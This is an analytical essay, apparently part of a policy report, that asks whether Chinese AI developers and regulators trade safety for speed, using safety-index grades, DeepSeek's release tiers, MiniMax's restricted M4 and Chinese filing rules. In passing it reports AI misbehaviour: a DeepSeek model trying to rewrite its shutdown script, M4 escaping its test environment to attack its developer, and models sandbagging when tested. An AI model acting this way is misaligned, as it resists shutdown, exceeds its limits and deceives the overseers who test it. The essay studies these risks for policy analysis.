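The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest to comparing companies across countries by a single method. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 from public documents and a survey. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas, and seven experts then graded each company in each area. The experts included Robert Trager, one of the three researchers behind *Safety Not Guaranteed*, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

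The Risk Assessment area covers tests for dangerous abilities, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, testing by outsiders before release, and rewards for people who report flaws.

| Company | Country | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk Assessment, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States (parent company) | C | C | C+ |
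| Meta | United States | D | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | United States | D | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | China | D | F | F |
| Mistral | France | not graded | F | F |

Overall, one company each from the United States, China and Europe failed, and Mistral came last. The Future of Life Institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem rather than a regional one. This is a good reason not to treat poor safety practice as a sign that a state is behind. xAI failed although the United States leads the world in AI, and Mistral is from France, which is behind but isn't a rival of the United States. If a careless company were enough to show that its state was gambling to catch up, we would have to conclude that both the United States and France were doing so.

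The grades for testing alone are less even than the overall grades. All three Chinese companies and Mistral failed, while xAI got a D-. The overall grades alone therefore make the Chinese companies look more typical than they are. Disclosure may explain part of the difference, because Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer the institute's survey. But xAI avoided an F without answering it, and Z.ai failed even though it answered.

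How strongly these F grades suggest that a lagging state is reckless depends heavily on which grades count as failing. Suppose a Chinese company in a reckless state would have a 90% chance of an F for testing. We can estimate the chance under ordinary competition from the three companies outside China that trail the leading three: Meta, xAI and Mistral. One of them got an F, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by a third, or 2.7. If a D- also counts as failing, two of the three failed, and the ratio is only about 1.35. Three companies are too few for a precise estimate, but both ratios suggest weak evidence. The three Chinese grades also aren't independent, since the companies share a regulator and disclosure habits.

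The institute kept 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition, so the grades can also be compared over time. Between the two editions, the three Chinese companies fell by an average of one step on the grading scale (such as from D to D-). The five American companies fell by an average of 0.4 steps, and the two trailing American ones, Meta and xAI, by 0.5. The Chinese companies therefore fell only about half a step further than the American ones, and a two-step change in one Chinese company's grade would shift their average by more than that.

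Letter grades also make small changes look large. OpenAI's C reflects a score of 2.28, 0.02 below a C+, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, may have lowered some grades without any change in testing.

The timing also doesn't fit well with the idea that being behind makes companies reckless. Between the two editions, the capability gap didn't clearly widen, and the United States relaxed its rules on selling H200 chips to China. If Chinese companies did become less careful over those months, they did so while their prospects were steady or improving.

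The index contains a clearer example of companies going back on commitments, and it comes from the leading state. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came near certain danger limits, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The best-documented retreats from caution so far, including the reported cut in OpenAI's testing time, are therefore American.

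### Look for tests that disappear

A low level of testing is weak evidence that a state is trading safety for speed, because it has many other possible explanations. If a developer drops tests it used to run, soon after the gap widens, that would be much stronger evidence. Domestic rivalry, a belief that weaker models are harmless and rules about content all predate the wider gap, so none of them readily explains why the tests stopped then. A chip shortage could explain the timing if tighter controls caused both the shortage and the wider gap, so the analyst should also check whether the developer cut its other work by as much.

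To notice such a drop, an analyst needs a list for each developer of the tests it reported for each flagship, who ran them, and whether the results came out by launch. When an item vanishes from the list, outside tests can help to show whether the developer stopped testing or only stopped publishing:

| Change from one flagship to the next | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| A test vanishes from the report, and outsiders find the safeguards as strong as before | The developer probably discloses less and tests as before |
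| A test vanishes, and outsiders find weaker safeguards | The developer probably tests less or repairs less |
| The same happens at trailing American and European companies | Something common to the industry is the cause |
| It happens only at Chinese companies, within months of a wider gap | Being behind, or the rivalry, is a plausible cause |

Suppose the pattern in the last row has a 40% chance of appearing if the lagging state is reckless and a 10% chance under ordinary competition. Because the pattern is four times as likely if the state is reckless, seeing it would raise the probability of recklessness from a starting value of 20% to 50%. These numbers are invented, but even with cautious ones, one dropped test is stronger evidence of recklessness than a low grade.

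Most Chinese developers publish so little about their testing that a cut would be hard to detect. If a company that publishes nothing and already has an F for testing halved its private testing, neither SemiAnalysis's count nor the index would change. A cut can show up only at the few labs that publish something, or in the behavior of the released models.

Z.ai is the best lab to watch for now, and it has recently become more open. It published no hacking results for GLM-5.2 in June 2026, but two months later, with GLM-5.3, it reported both models' scores on ExploitBench, the set of attack-building problems that CAISI had used. Z.ai reported 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and CAISI reported 21.4, which is close enough, given differences in setup, to suggest that Z.ai tested honestly. DeepSeek has published a policy on when it will release its strongest models, which outsiders can check its releases against.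 If either company abandons these practices in 2027, outsiders will be able to see the change.

Ahmed thinks the gap could widen to nine months because of export controls, China's still-maturing chips and a crackdown on distillation. If it does, analysts can compare models released before and after, using the fall of 2026 as the baseline. They can build part of that baseline later, because the weights of older Chinese models stay available. Running CAISI's 30 hacking requests on GLM-5, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Z.ai's next model, on the same machines and in the same week, would show whether the safeguards got weaker after the gap widened.

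## See whether dangerous models are held back

Safety tests achieve little unless a bad result can stop or change a release, so we also need to know what developers do when a finished model worries them.

A developer that holds back a dangerous model has already paid to train it, and loses sales and users to rivals while it waits. The model also falls further behind the leader, so one that is five months behind when finished is seven months behind if released after a two-month delay. A reckless laggard would be unwilling to accept these losses. A written policy requires much less sacrifice, so even a reckless developer might publish one to reassure customers.

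Holding back a finished model is stronger evidence against recklessness than publishing a policy on dangerous models. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the probability that a state is reckless starts at 20%. If 60% of developers in a reckless state would publish such a policy, against 70% under ordinary competition, seeing a developer publish one lowers that probability to about 18%. If 5% in a reckless state would hold back a finished flagship for two months on safety grounds, against 20% under ordinary competition, seeing a developer do so lowers it from 20% to about 6%.

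### DeepSeek's rules for releasing weights

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on large-scale risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation such as mass deception, and loss of control, which includes models that copy or improve themselves without human direction. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes it as the first Chinese policy of its kind written specifically for open weights.

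DeepSeek will approve a model's hosted service and its open weights separately. On its own service, DeepSeek can filter requests and answers, but those filters don't come with a downloaded model, so it will test without them every model it plans to publish, in all four risk areas. The evaluations cover what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards work. 刘 explains that DeepSeek doesn't treat a model that can deceive people the same way as one that also tends to. That distinction is less reassuring for open weights, because a user can retrain a model to change its tendencies.

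In each risk area, DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest open-weight model available and with the leading closed models. The comparison puts it in one of three tiers:

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analyze the model against red lines, reduce the risks, test without service filters, consider a phased release and get approval from its ethics committee |
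| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Document a safety margin below the red lines and get the committee's approval |

A red line marks a level of danger that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after safeguards. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

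The policy refers to categories of red lines in the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI published with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. About a week earlier, Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. Using outsiders' categories makes it harder for DeepSeek to ignore an awkward danger. But DeepSeek still decides how close a model comes to a red line, and according to ChinaTechNews it relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits. It also hasn't committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses, so outsiders couldn't check whether an L3 model had a margin.

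DeepSeek's ethics committee must have at least seven members. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* says they come from teams including security and legal, but also product and operations. DeepSeek may invite outside experts when necessary. The policy keeps the staff who evaluate models organizationally separate from those who manage releases. That should help, though everyone involved still works for a company that benefits from launching.

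### A moving threshold

The tiers depend on what other developers have released, so a model can move to a lower tier without becoming any safer. In this invented example, DeepSeek has two unreleased models, which score 65 and 86 on a hacking test:

| Situation | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Model scoring 65 | Model scoring 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60 | 85 | L2 | L3 |
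| A Chinese rival publishes stronger weights | 70 | 85 | L1 | L3 |
| An American company then launches a stronger closed model | 70 | 95 | L1 | L2 |

Both models get a lighter review because competitors moved ahead. A developer that trails the American frontier in every risk area never reaches L3, so the strictest rule doesn't apply to it. A developer could reach L3 in one area, such as hacking, while trailing in the others, which is a good reason to set the tiers separately for each risk.

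Many companies can raise the lower threshold. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open-weight models. Even if six of them hold back a dangerous model, DeepSeek can use one published by the seventh as its new reference point. The least careful developer therefore has the most influence over how strict DeepSeek's rules are.

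Restraint by American companies could have the opposite effect. If they keep their strongest models off the market, the upper threshold stays where it is and DeepSeek reaches L3 sooner. It is unclear whether a model available only to selected customers would count toward the threshold. ChinaTechNews describes the reference models as closed models that customers' software can use through an API. Yicai Global refers more loosely to frontier models "under controlled channels".

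### Sensible caution or a way around it

The tiers make sense if the aim is to limit *added* risk, since withholding a model protects few people when a stronger one is already available to download. Even at L1, DeepSeek still has to test the model without its service filters, so the tier isn't an exemption.

But comparing only abilities can underestimate the added risk. Running a model as large as Kimi K3 takes a lot of expensive hardware. Many more attackers could run a model with nearly the same hacking ability and a hundredth of the parameters, yet it would be in L1. The risk can also grow if several developers in turn each publish a model slightly stronger than the last, because each adds little danger but together they add a lot. DeepSeek's L2 review is meant to catch such a release by DeepSeek, but it does nothing about releases by developers without a similar policy.

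The rule could also help a laggard avoid restraint. DeepSeek could wait for Moonshot to publish a stronger model, then move its own from L2 to L1 and release it without the extra review. This alone wouldn't prove bad faith, since a developer concerned with added risk might do the same. The reasons it gave would be more revealing. A careful developer would run both models through the same tests and consider how cheaply people could run each one, while a developer trying to avoid the review would point to Moonshot's launch and drop the tests it had already started.

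L2 is the better test of restraint, because a DeepSeek model at that level would match or exceed every published model in a dangerous ability. DeepSeek couldn't excuse releasing it by pointing to a stronger model that people can already download.

It's hard to tell from the policy's text whether China is a reckless laggard, because a hostile laggard and an ordinary company might both take more precautions as they catch up. Tying safety to competitors' behavior isn't particularly Chinese, since some leading American companies have made their promises to pause depend on what rivals do.

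### What MiniMax has held back

MiniMax went further than publishing a policy when it launched its flagship M4 in early December 2026 with some abilities restricted. It offers those abilities separately to a small number of Chinese research institutions. According to Ma, MiniMax had found that M4 could break published encryption schemes that no one was publicly known to have broken, and could find serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. M4 could also combine flaws to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure, so the company strengthened its defenses.

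MiniMax places M4 at the frontier of Chinese and open models. Antipov (2026) reports in *Китайская MiniMax создала настолько опасный ИИ, что он атаковал собственных разработчиков* that MiniMax also admits M4 is well behind the best foreign models. M4 would therefore probably be in L2 under DeepSeek's scheme. A company that is behind and short of computing power has made its product less useful to some paying customers. If the restrictions work, this is real evidence against recklessness.

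The delay in publishing M4's weights is weaker evidence. MiniMax plans to publish them after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). But it already sells access to M4, so it can earn money during the wait, and other companies can't undercut it by offering the same model until they have the weights. The delay would be stronger evidence if the evaluators found a problem and MiniMax held the weights past its target date to fix it.

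MiniMax also has an internal model called MIM that outsiders can't download or use through an API, though qualified researchers can ask for access. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) reports that MIM broke several encryption schemes and solved 55 previously unsolved problems in a code-breaking challenge. MiniMax published the attack code, but this probably did little harm because the schemes were competition and research designs, not the standards that protect everyday communications.

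Companies also withhold models for commercial reasons. CIW's *MiniMax closes its weights as China’s open-source era fades* reports that MiniMax withheld the weights of an earlier model, M2.7, while selling access to it. Z.ai did much the same with GLM-5 Turbo. Free weights had helped Chinese labs attract developers, and the labs later wanted to earn more from them. Closing a model can limit its reach, since Z.ai's models spread around the world because they were free, as The Next Web notes. But a desire for revenue doesn't easily explain why MiniMax gives its paying customers a weakened version of M4.

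Government control might explain it. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that officials discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models in July 2026 on national security grounds. Giving M4's full abilities only to Chinese institutions would fit such a policy. Other evidence makes a general order to close models less likely. Webster (2026) quotes Xi Jinping calling that July for China to "encourage open source and openness". *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) cites Chinese state media reports from October that both companies had been cleared to offer their models abroad.

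Even if MiniMax restricted public use of M4 out of caution, that is little evidence of limits on military or intelligence use, because a state could use a version that the public never sees.

When M4's weights appear, outsiders can check whether the restrictions were built into the model or were only filters on the hosted service. If the downloaded model is much better at hacking than the hosted one, MiniMax will have withheld the ability only until publication. If it is equally weak, outsiders can test how much retraining it takes to restore the ability.

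### Which Chinese steps are acts so far

Ma also writes that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reportedly disclosed new restrictions to curb misuse, but doesn't say which models the restrictions affect. Ma's newspaper, the Global Times, is Chinese state media and presents these steps as proof of responsible conduct, so the claims need checking. Still, a state newspaper's praise for delays is slight evidence that officials aren't pressing developers to hurry.

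| Developer | What it has announced | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Tiers, tests without service filters and committee approval | No known case yet of a model held back under the policy |
| MiniMax | Safety evaluations before M4's weights come out | Sells a restricted M4 and keeps MIM internal |
| Moonshot | New restrictions, reportedly | Offered K3 and K3.1 Pro as services before publishing the weights, with no known safety reason |
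| Alibaba and Tencent | New restrictions, reportedly | No named model held back |

### Delays in the leading state

The clearest case of a company holding back a finished model is that of OpenAI, in the United States. It shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters, September 2026). Shelving a named model is stronger evidence of restraint than planning to review future ones. The commercial cost was limited, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

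Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run comes at an earlier stage. It lasts at least six weeks, and the company is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days. A long delay can therefore do little to slow progress.

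An American company with a lead of four to seven months can delay a model by six weeks and probably stay ahead. The same delay would put a Chinese company further behind, so a delay of a given length is stronger evidence of caution from a company that is already behind.

Comparing what American and Chinese developers do at the same level of ability is fairer to the Chinese than counting withheld models, because American companies reach new dangerous abilities first and so have more occasions to hold something back. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* describes Anthropic's Mythos as too powerful to release to the general public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro even though the model had matched Mythos 5 on AISI's three simulated networks. This suggests that Moonshot was less cautious than Anthropic at a similar level of hacking ability. But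 three networks are a narrow test, and Moonshot may have thought that defenders had been able to prepare since Mythos 5 appeared in June.

Anthropic's delay also gives analysts a chance to see whether Chinese labs keep up their testing or cut it to overtake the leader. The chance may be brief, since Anthropic plans to start training in January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposes an American pause that doesn't include China, according to Ma.

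### How to tell whether DeepSeek's policy binds

DeepSeek's next flagship model will be the first good test. V4's weights were already public when DeepSeek released it as a preview in April 2026. Now that the hosted service and the weights need separate approval, outsiders can measure how long DeepSeek waits between launching the service and publishing the weights. DeepSeek has also promised to state, on the page describing each new model, which risks it evaluated and why it published the model.

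| What outsiders see | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek offers a named model as a service but withholds its weights because of a stated risk | The policy binds |
| DeepSeek publishes a weaker version and keeps the stronger one | The policy probably binds, at a lower cost to the company |
| Every new model falls into L1 | Nobody has yet learned whether the stricter rules bind |
| DeepSeek publishes an L2 model without finishing the required tests | The company has waived its own rule |
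| The promised statement is missing | DeepSeek is neglecting even a cheap commitment |

The public may never learn of a model that was held back entirely, so the absence of a known case is only weak evidence that the policy doesn't constrain releases. A waiver may be just as hard to detect. A release shortly after a rival's launch doesn't prove that the policy was waived, because launches often fall close together by chance. Stronger evidence would be a staff account or a document showing that DeepSeek planned further tests and dropped them after the rival's launch.

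It would also matter which rival's launch preceded the waiver. A Moonshot launch would point to domestic competition, while after an American launch, China's position in the race would be a more plausible cause. A request from Chinese officials would connect the waiver to the state.

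## Read changes in filing and licensing rules

A government can trade safety for speed by dropping a check that developers must pass before launch, or by letting a favored developer skip it. Rule changes are dated and signed, so an analyst doesn't have to guess whether the state was involved. It is harder to tell which danger the rule protected against. Most of what Chinese regulators check before a launch has little to do with hacking, weapons or loss of control, so Beijing could loosen its AI rules a good deal without making a catastrophe more likely.

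### How the filing works

The filing requirement for chatbots comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. According to The Diplomat's *China Signals a Loosening of Data and AI Governance* (2024), services with "the attributes of public opinion or the capacity for social mobilization" need a security assessment and a filing before launch. In practice, this category covers most chatbots and image generators open to the public.

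The detailed tests come from TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). TC260 is China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. A developer goes through roughly these steps:

1. **Check the training data.** The developer drops any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". People then inspect at least 4,000 random items, of which at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. Software inspects at least a tenth of all the data, and there the pass mark is 98%.
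2. **Test the answers.** The developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and draws at least 1,000 for each of three checks, one by people, one by keyword and one by a classifier. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable in each.
3. **Test the refusals.** Out of at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, it must refuse 95%. Out of 300 that it should answer, including some on China's political system and history, it may refuse no more than 5%.
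4. **Sign the report.** The company's legal representative signs, along with the managers responsible for the assessment and for its legal part. The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else.
5. **Apply.** The developer goes through the regulator's local office, and the national office completes the filing.

The regulator also runs its own checks. Singer and Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describe special teams that audit how models respond to politically sensitive questions.

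Failing one of the requirements doesn't automatically end an application. The developer can explain that another measure has the same effect, or describe how it plans to fix the problem. This gives officials some discretion, so they could become more lenient without changing the rules.

An app that only calls an already filed model can follow a simpler process and register with the local office. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice listing the latest totals, says that apps already online must display the name and filing or registration number of the model they use.

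Updates get less attention. TC260 requires companies to have a procedure for repeating the assessment in-house after an important update. The regulator's notice for September and October 2026 records 133 new filings but only one change to an existing filing. Chinese labs update their models much more often than that, so most updates either count as new filings or don't appear in the notices at all. This matters because an update can make a model far better at hacking, as happened with GLM-5.3.

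### What the assessment leaves out

TC260 lists 31 risks that the training data and the model's answers must avoid:

| Group | Risks | Minimum test questions for each |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 |
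| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 20 |

None of the 31 is about a model's ability to hack, help build a weapon or escape human control. The first group includes the promotion of terrorism and threats to national security, so a developer might include some questions about weapons, but the list doesn't require any. Under a general clause elsewhere, companies should be careful with AI that may deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and should watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. That clause has no test questions or pass mark.

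An average pass mark can also miss rare, severe dangers, so tests for these need their own limit. Suppose a developer added 20 questions about biological weapons to its bank of 2,000, and the model gave dangerous answers to all of them. A random draw of 1,000 questions would include about ten of these. If the model answered everything else acceptably, it would score 99%, well above the 90% pass mark.

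The filing may not cover the publication of weights either, although publication can't be reversed. TC260 defines a provider as someone who offers a service to the public through an interactive or programmable interface, and putting a file online for others to download isn't obviously such a service. The definition also doesn't cover a model that a lab uses only internally or one built for the military, so the uses closest to what the race models mean by deployment seem to fall largely outside the procedure.

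If Beijing halved the number of political questions, labs would save some time, and their tests for hacking ability would stay as they were. Some staff might be free to do more of those tests. Labs use similar classifiers and refusal training for both kinds of safety, so a very deep cut in content rules could weaken other safeguards too. An analyst who sees a headline about looser Chinese AI rules should first find out which rules changed.

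### What changed, and for which risk

Before it regulated chatbots, China issued a rule on recommendation algorithms in December 2021. The rule created a registry in which developers describe how they train and use an algorithm, and required them to write a security self-assessment. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) identifies control of information as a central goal of this rule, the 2022 rule on synthetic media and the first draft rule on generative AI.

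That draft appeared in April 2023. It required both training data and answers to be "true and accurate", a standard Sheehan thought chatbots might never meet. Chinese scholars held discussions and published proposed changes, and large companies, especially Baidu, lobbied quietly. The final measures came out in July and were much less restrictive.

The July measures were looser than the April draft, but the draft never took effect, and the measures were stricter than the rules in force at the beginning of 2023. They also delayed Chinese companies, since The Diplomat reports that the leading internet companies had to wait for approval in the first half of 2023 before offering their language models to the public. In August, Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store before the measures took effect. The government made its companies wait less than a year after ChatGPT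 had shocked Chinese developers, and when the US had just cut off access to their best chips, which suggests that it was not willing to sacrifice everything for speed.

The next step followed the same pattern. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) came out in October 2023. The final version of February 2024 dropped some of the draft's strictest requirements but added a requirement to assess the supply chain behind a model's hardware and software. About two weeks later, Premier Li Qiang called for "a relaxed environment" for the AI industry.

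A national standard with the same title, from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. It keeps the 31 risks and the 90% pass mark for answers. It adds rules for models that run on phones and regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behavior. Other parts are looser. For example, TC260 had told companies to act against a user after three forbidden requests in a row or five in a day, but companies now set the number themselves.

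The requirements no longer include the general clause about self-copying AI and weapons, which first appeared a year and a half earlier. Removing it probably changed little in practice, because no company had to pass a test on it, though taken alone the removal looks like a move away from guarding against catastrophe. The standard's translators at Georgetown University doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter parts, given the "cutthroat competition" and rapid updates in the Chinese industry. If they are right, competition within China would weaken the rules even without a race against other countries.

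While the clause disappeared from the filing standard, a separate series of guidance documents gave the same dangers much more space. TC260 published the first two versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the second version's many contributors include Alibaba, Huawei, and influential technical bodies close to the government. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) announced the third version on September 14, 2026, and credited the internet regulator with guiding the work.

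TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) discusses models that rewrite or disable their shutdown scripts, models that deliberately do worse when they notice they are being tested, and models that break out of a test environment and attack real systems. It warns that AI may be starting to speed up its own improvement, and it calls for research into common rules on catastrophic risks. It also lists as a risk that safeguards can be removed from open models.

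The same document calls promoting AI innovation the first priority and recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try new technology under supervision with some room for error. A sandbox can be a careful experiment or effectively an exemption, depending on what the company has to test before it enters and who can stop the trial.

Framework 3.0 isn't binding. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to, in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical center of the internet regulator, acknowledges in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that there is still no regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components or the strength of safeguards. Officials who wanted labs to rush would have little reason to publicize these gaps,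 though describing them takes much less work than closing them.

| Date | Change | Content and data | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Interim Measures | Looser than the draft, tighter than before | Little change |
| February 2024 | TC260's tests for filing | Looser than the draft | Slightly tighter, through one general clause |
| March 2025 | Labeling rules for AI-made content, in force from September | Tighter | No change |
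| November 2025 | National standard takes effect | Mixed | Slightly looser, since the clause is gone |
| July 2026 | Authorities begin work on a safety benchmark for large models | Probably tighter once finished | Probably little change |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Broader guidance | Tighter guidance, with no binding tests |

The two right-hand columns don't move together. An analyst who put all these changes on a single scale from strict to lax would miss that.

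### Read the filing counts

The regulator publishes the number of completed filings about every two months. *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, from Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital rules, gives 302 by the end of 2024. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives 988 by the end of June 2026. Subtracting the filings announced for the first half of 2026 from that total leaves 748 at the end of 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* gives the figures for spring 2026, and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives those for July and August.

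| Period | New filings | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August to December 2023 | 64 | 14 |
| 2024 | 238 | 20 |
| 2025 | 446 | 37 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 24 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 36 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 60 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 62 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 67 |

Filings rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024, which Singer and Sheehan cite as a sign that the regulator had become more confident about controlling what chatbots say. But the measures took effect in mid-August 2023, so the 2023 count covers four and a half months, and the monthly pace rose by only about 40%. The larger increase came later. By the fall of 2026, the pace was more than three times that of 2024.

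A rising count can mean that more companies are applying or that approval has become easier. These invented figures show how the same count can come from either:

| | Applications, first year | Approved | Applications, second year | Approved | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More applicants | 300 | 240 | 600 | 480 | 20% in both years |
| Easier approval | 600 | 240 | 600 | 480 | Falls from 60% to 20% |

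Approvals double in both cases, so only the refusal rate distinguishes them. The regulator's notices on AI filings list only the successful ones, but it could publish a refusal rate too. Chik reports in *China approved more than 90 per cent of overseas data transfers* that the agency disclosed an approval rate for companies wanting to send data abroad in 2024.

The time from application to approval would also help. If it fell from 90 days to 30 while applications grew, the regulator might have become less thorough, but it might also have hired more reviewers or received better-prepared applications, since TC260's pass marks let companies check in advance whether they are likely to succeed. A falling refusal rate could likewise reflect lower standards or better preparation. An outsider can look for a drop in standards by putting the same sensitive questions to services filed in different years.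 If services filed in 2026 failed much more often than those filed in 2024, easier approval would be a more plausible explanation than better preparation.

A rising count can also reflect stricter enforcement, which forces services that had been running without a filing to apply.

The lighter route is growing faster than the full one. New registrations of apps rose from 68 in May and June 2026 to 224 in September and October, while new filings rose by only 11%. The most likely reason is that more companies are building products on existing models. The notices still limit the lighter route to apps that call a model with a completed filing. The growth would be more worrying if officials had begun to let developers of new models use that route.

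The labs that matter most for catastrophic risk account for a small share of these totals. Even if each of the nine leading companies that SemiAnalysis reviewed had filed ten services, those would be about 7% of the 1,245 filings completed by the end of October 2026. Officials could therefore waive every check for all nine companies without visibly changing the trend.

### Does Beijing loosen control when it feels behind?

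Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese AI policy moves in cycles. Leaders loosen control and use technology to drive growth when they feel technologically weak, then tighten ideological control again when they feel strong. The economy also matters, because it can better withstand a crackdown when growth is high.

| Era | Confidence in Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Low, with China catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Few rules and heavy investment |
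| 2020 to late 2022 | High | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, first rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Low after ChatGPT and the chip controls | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, high youth unemployment | Softer rules on generative AI |
| From early 2025 | High after DeepSeek's R1 | Weak | Mixed |

If they are right, a state that is behind does relax its rules because it is behind, much as the argument about reckless laggards predicts. The record gives this some support. The strict draft of April 2023 became the softer measures of July, and the leading legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of the change with a phrase common in Party circles: failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

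But the regulator wrote the strict draft five months after ChatGPT appeared and six months after the first chip controls, when confidence should have been near its lowest. Singer and Sheehan say this was because officials at first kept to their usual approach. That is plausible, and it means the cycle has a delay. An analyst who looks for looser rules within weeks of a new export control is probably looking too early.

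A bigger difficulty is that confidence and growth both fell in 2022. China could therefore have softened the rules only because of unemployment and a property crisis, not because it was behind in AI. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, was the second signatory of the July measures, which suggests the economy had at least some influence.

Singer and Sheehan see 2025 as the first time since 2017 that the two factors moved in opposite directions. R1 restored confidence, but the economy stayed weak, and venture capital for Chinese AI startups fell by almost half in a year. Rules should have tightened if confidence drives policy, or stayed loose if the economy does. Beijing introduced labeling rules that year, provincial officials reportedly began screening investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's managers, and some of DeepSeek's staff reportedly had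 to hand in their passports. Yet filings sped up, and the new national standard gave companies more freedom in some places. On balance, this slightly favors confidence, but screening investors and holding passports are ways to protect secrets and have nothing to do with how safe a model is.

The first era may be a better test than they suggest. By their figures, growth was steady at about 6.5% while China saw itself as catching up, so the two factors favored different policies. Policy was loose, as the confidence explanation predicts, but hardly any country had rules for AI in 2017, so loose policy then needs little explanation.

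The cycle is also mainly about ideological control. Beijing's interest in catastrophic risk grew during the years when it softened its content rules. Chinese representatives attended the first AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, TC260 put its clause on self-copying AI and weapons into the 2024 standard, and in July 2024 the Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. If low confidence in those years had made China reckless about catastrophe, its interest in these risks should have shrunk.

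Suppose the gap widens to nine months in 2027 and Beijing then relaxes its content rules. Singer and Sheehan's cycle would lead us to expect that even from an ordinary Chinese government. To use invented numbers, if the chance of relaxation is 70% under a reckless government and 50% otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 1.4, and a 20% starting probability of recklessness rises to only 26%.

Beijing also has some reason to think its rules haven't slowed AI development much. Since August 2023, Chinese labs have had to file their public chatbots, and they have still narrowed the gap to roughly four to seven months. They might have done so faster without the filing requirement, and the softening of the final rules may have helped. But a government that has watched its companies catch up under these rules has less reason to scrap them than one that blames the rules for its position.

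### Compare with Washington and Brussels

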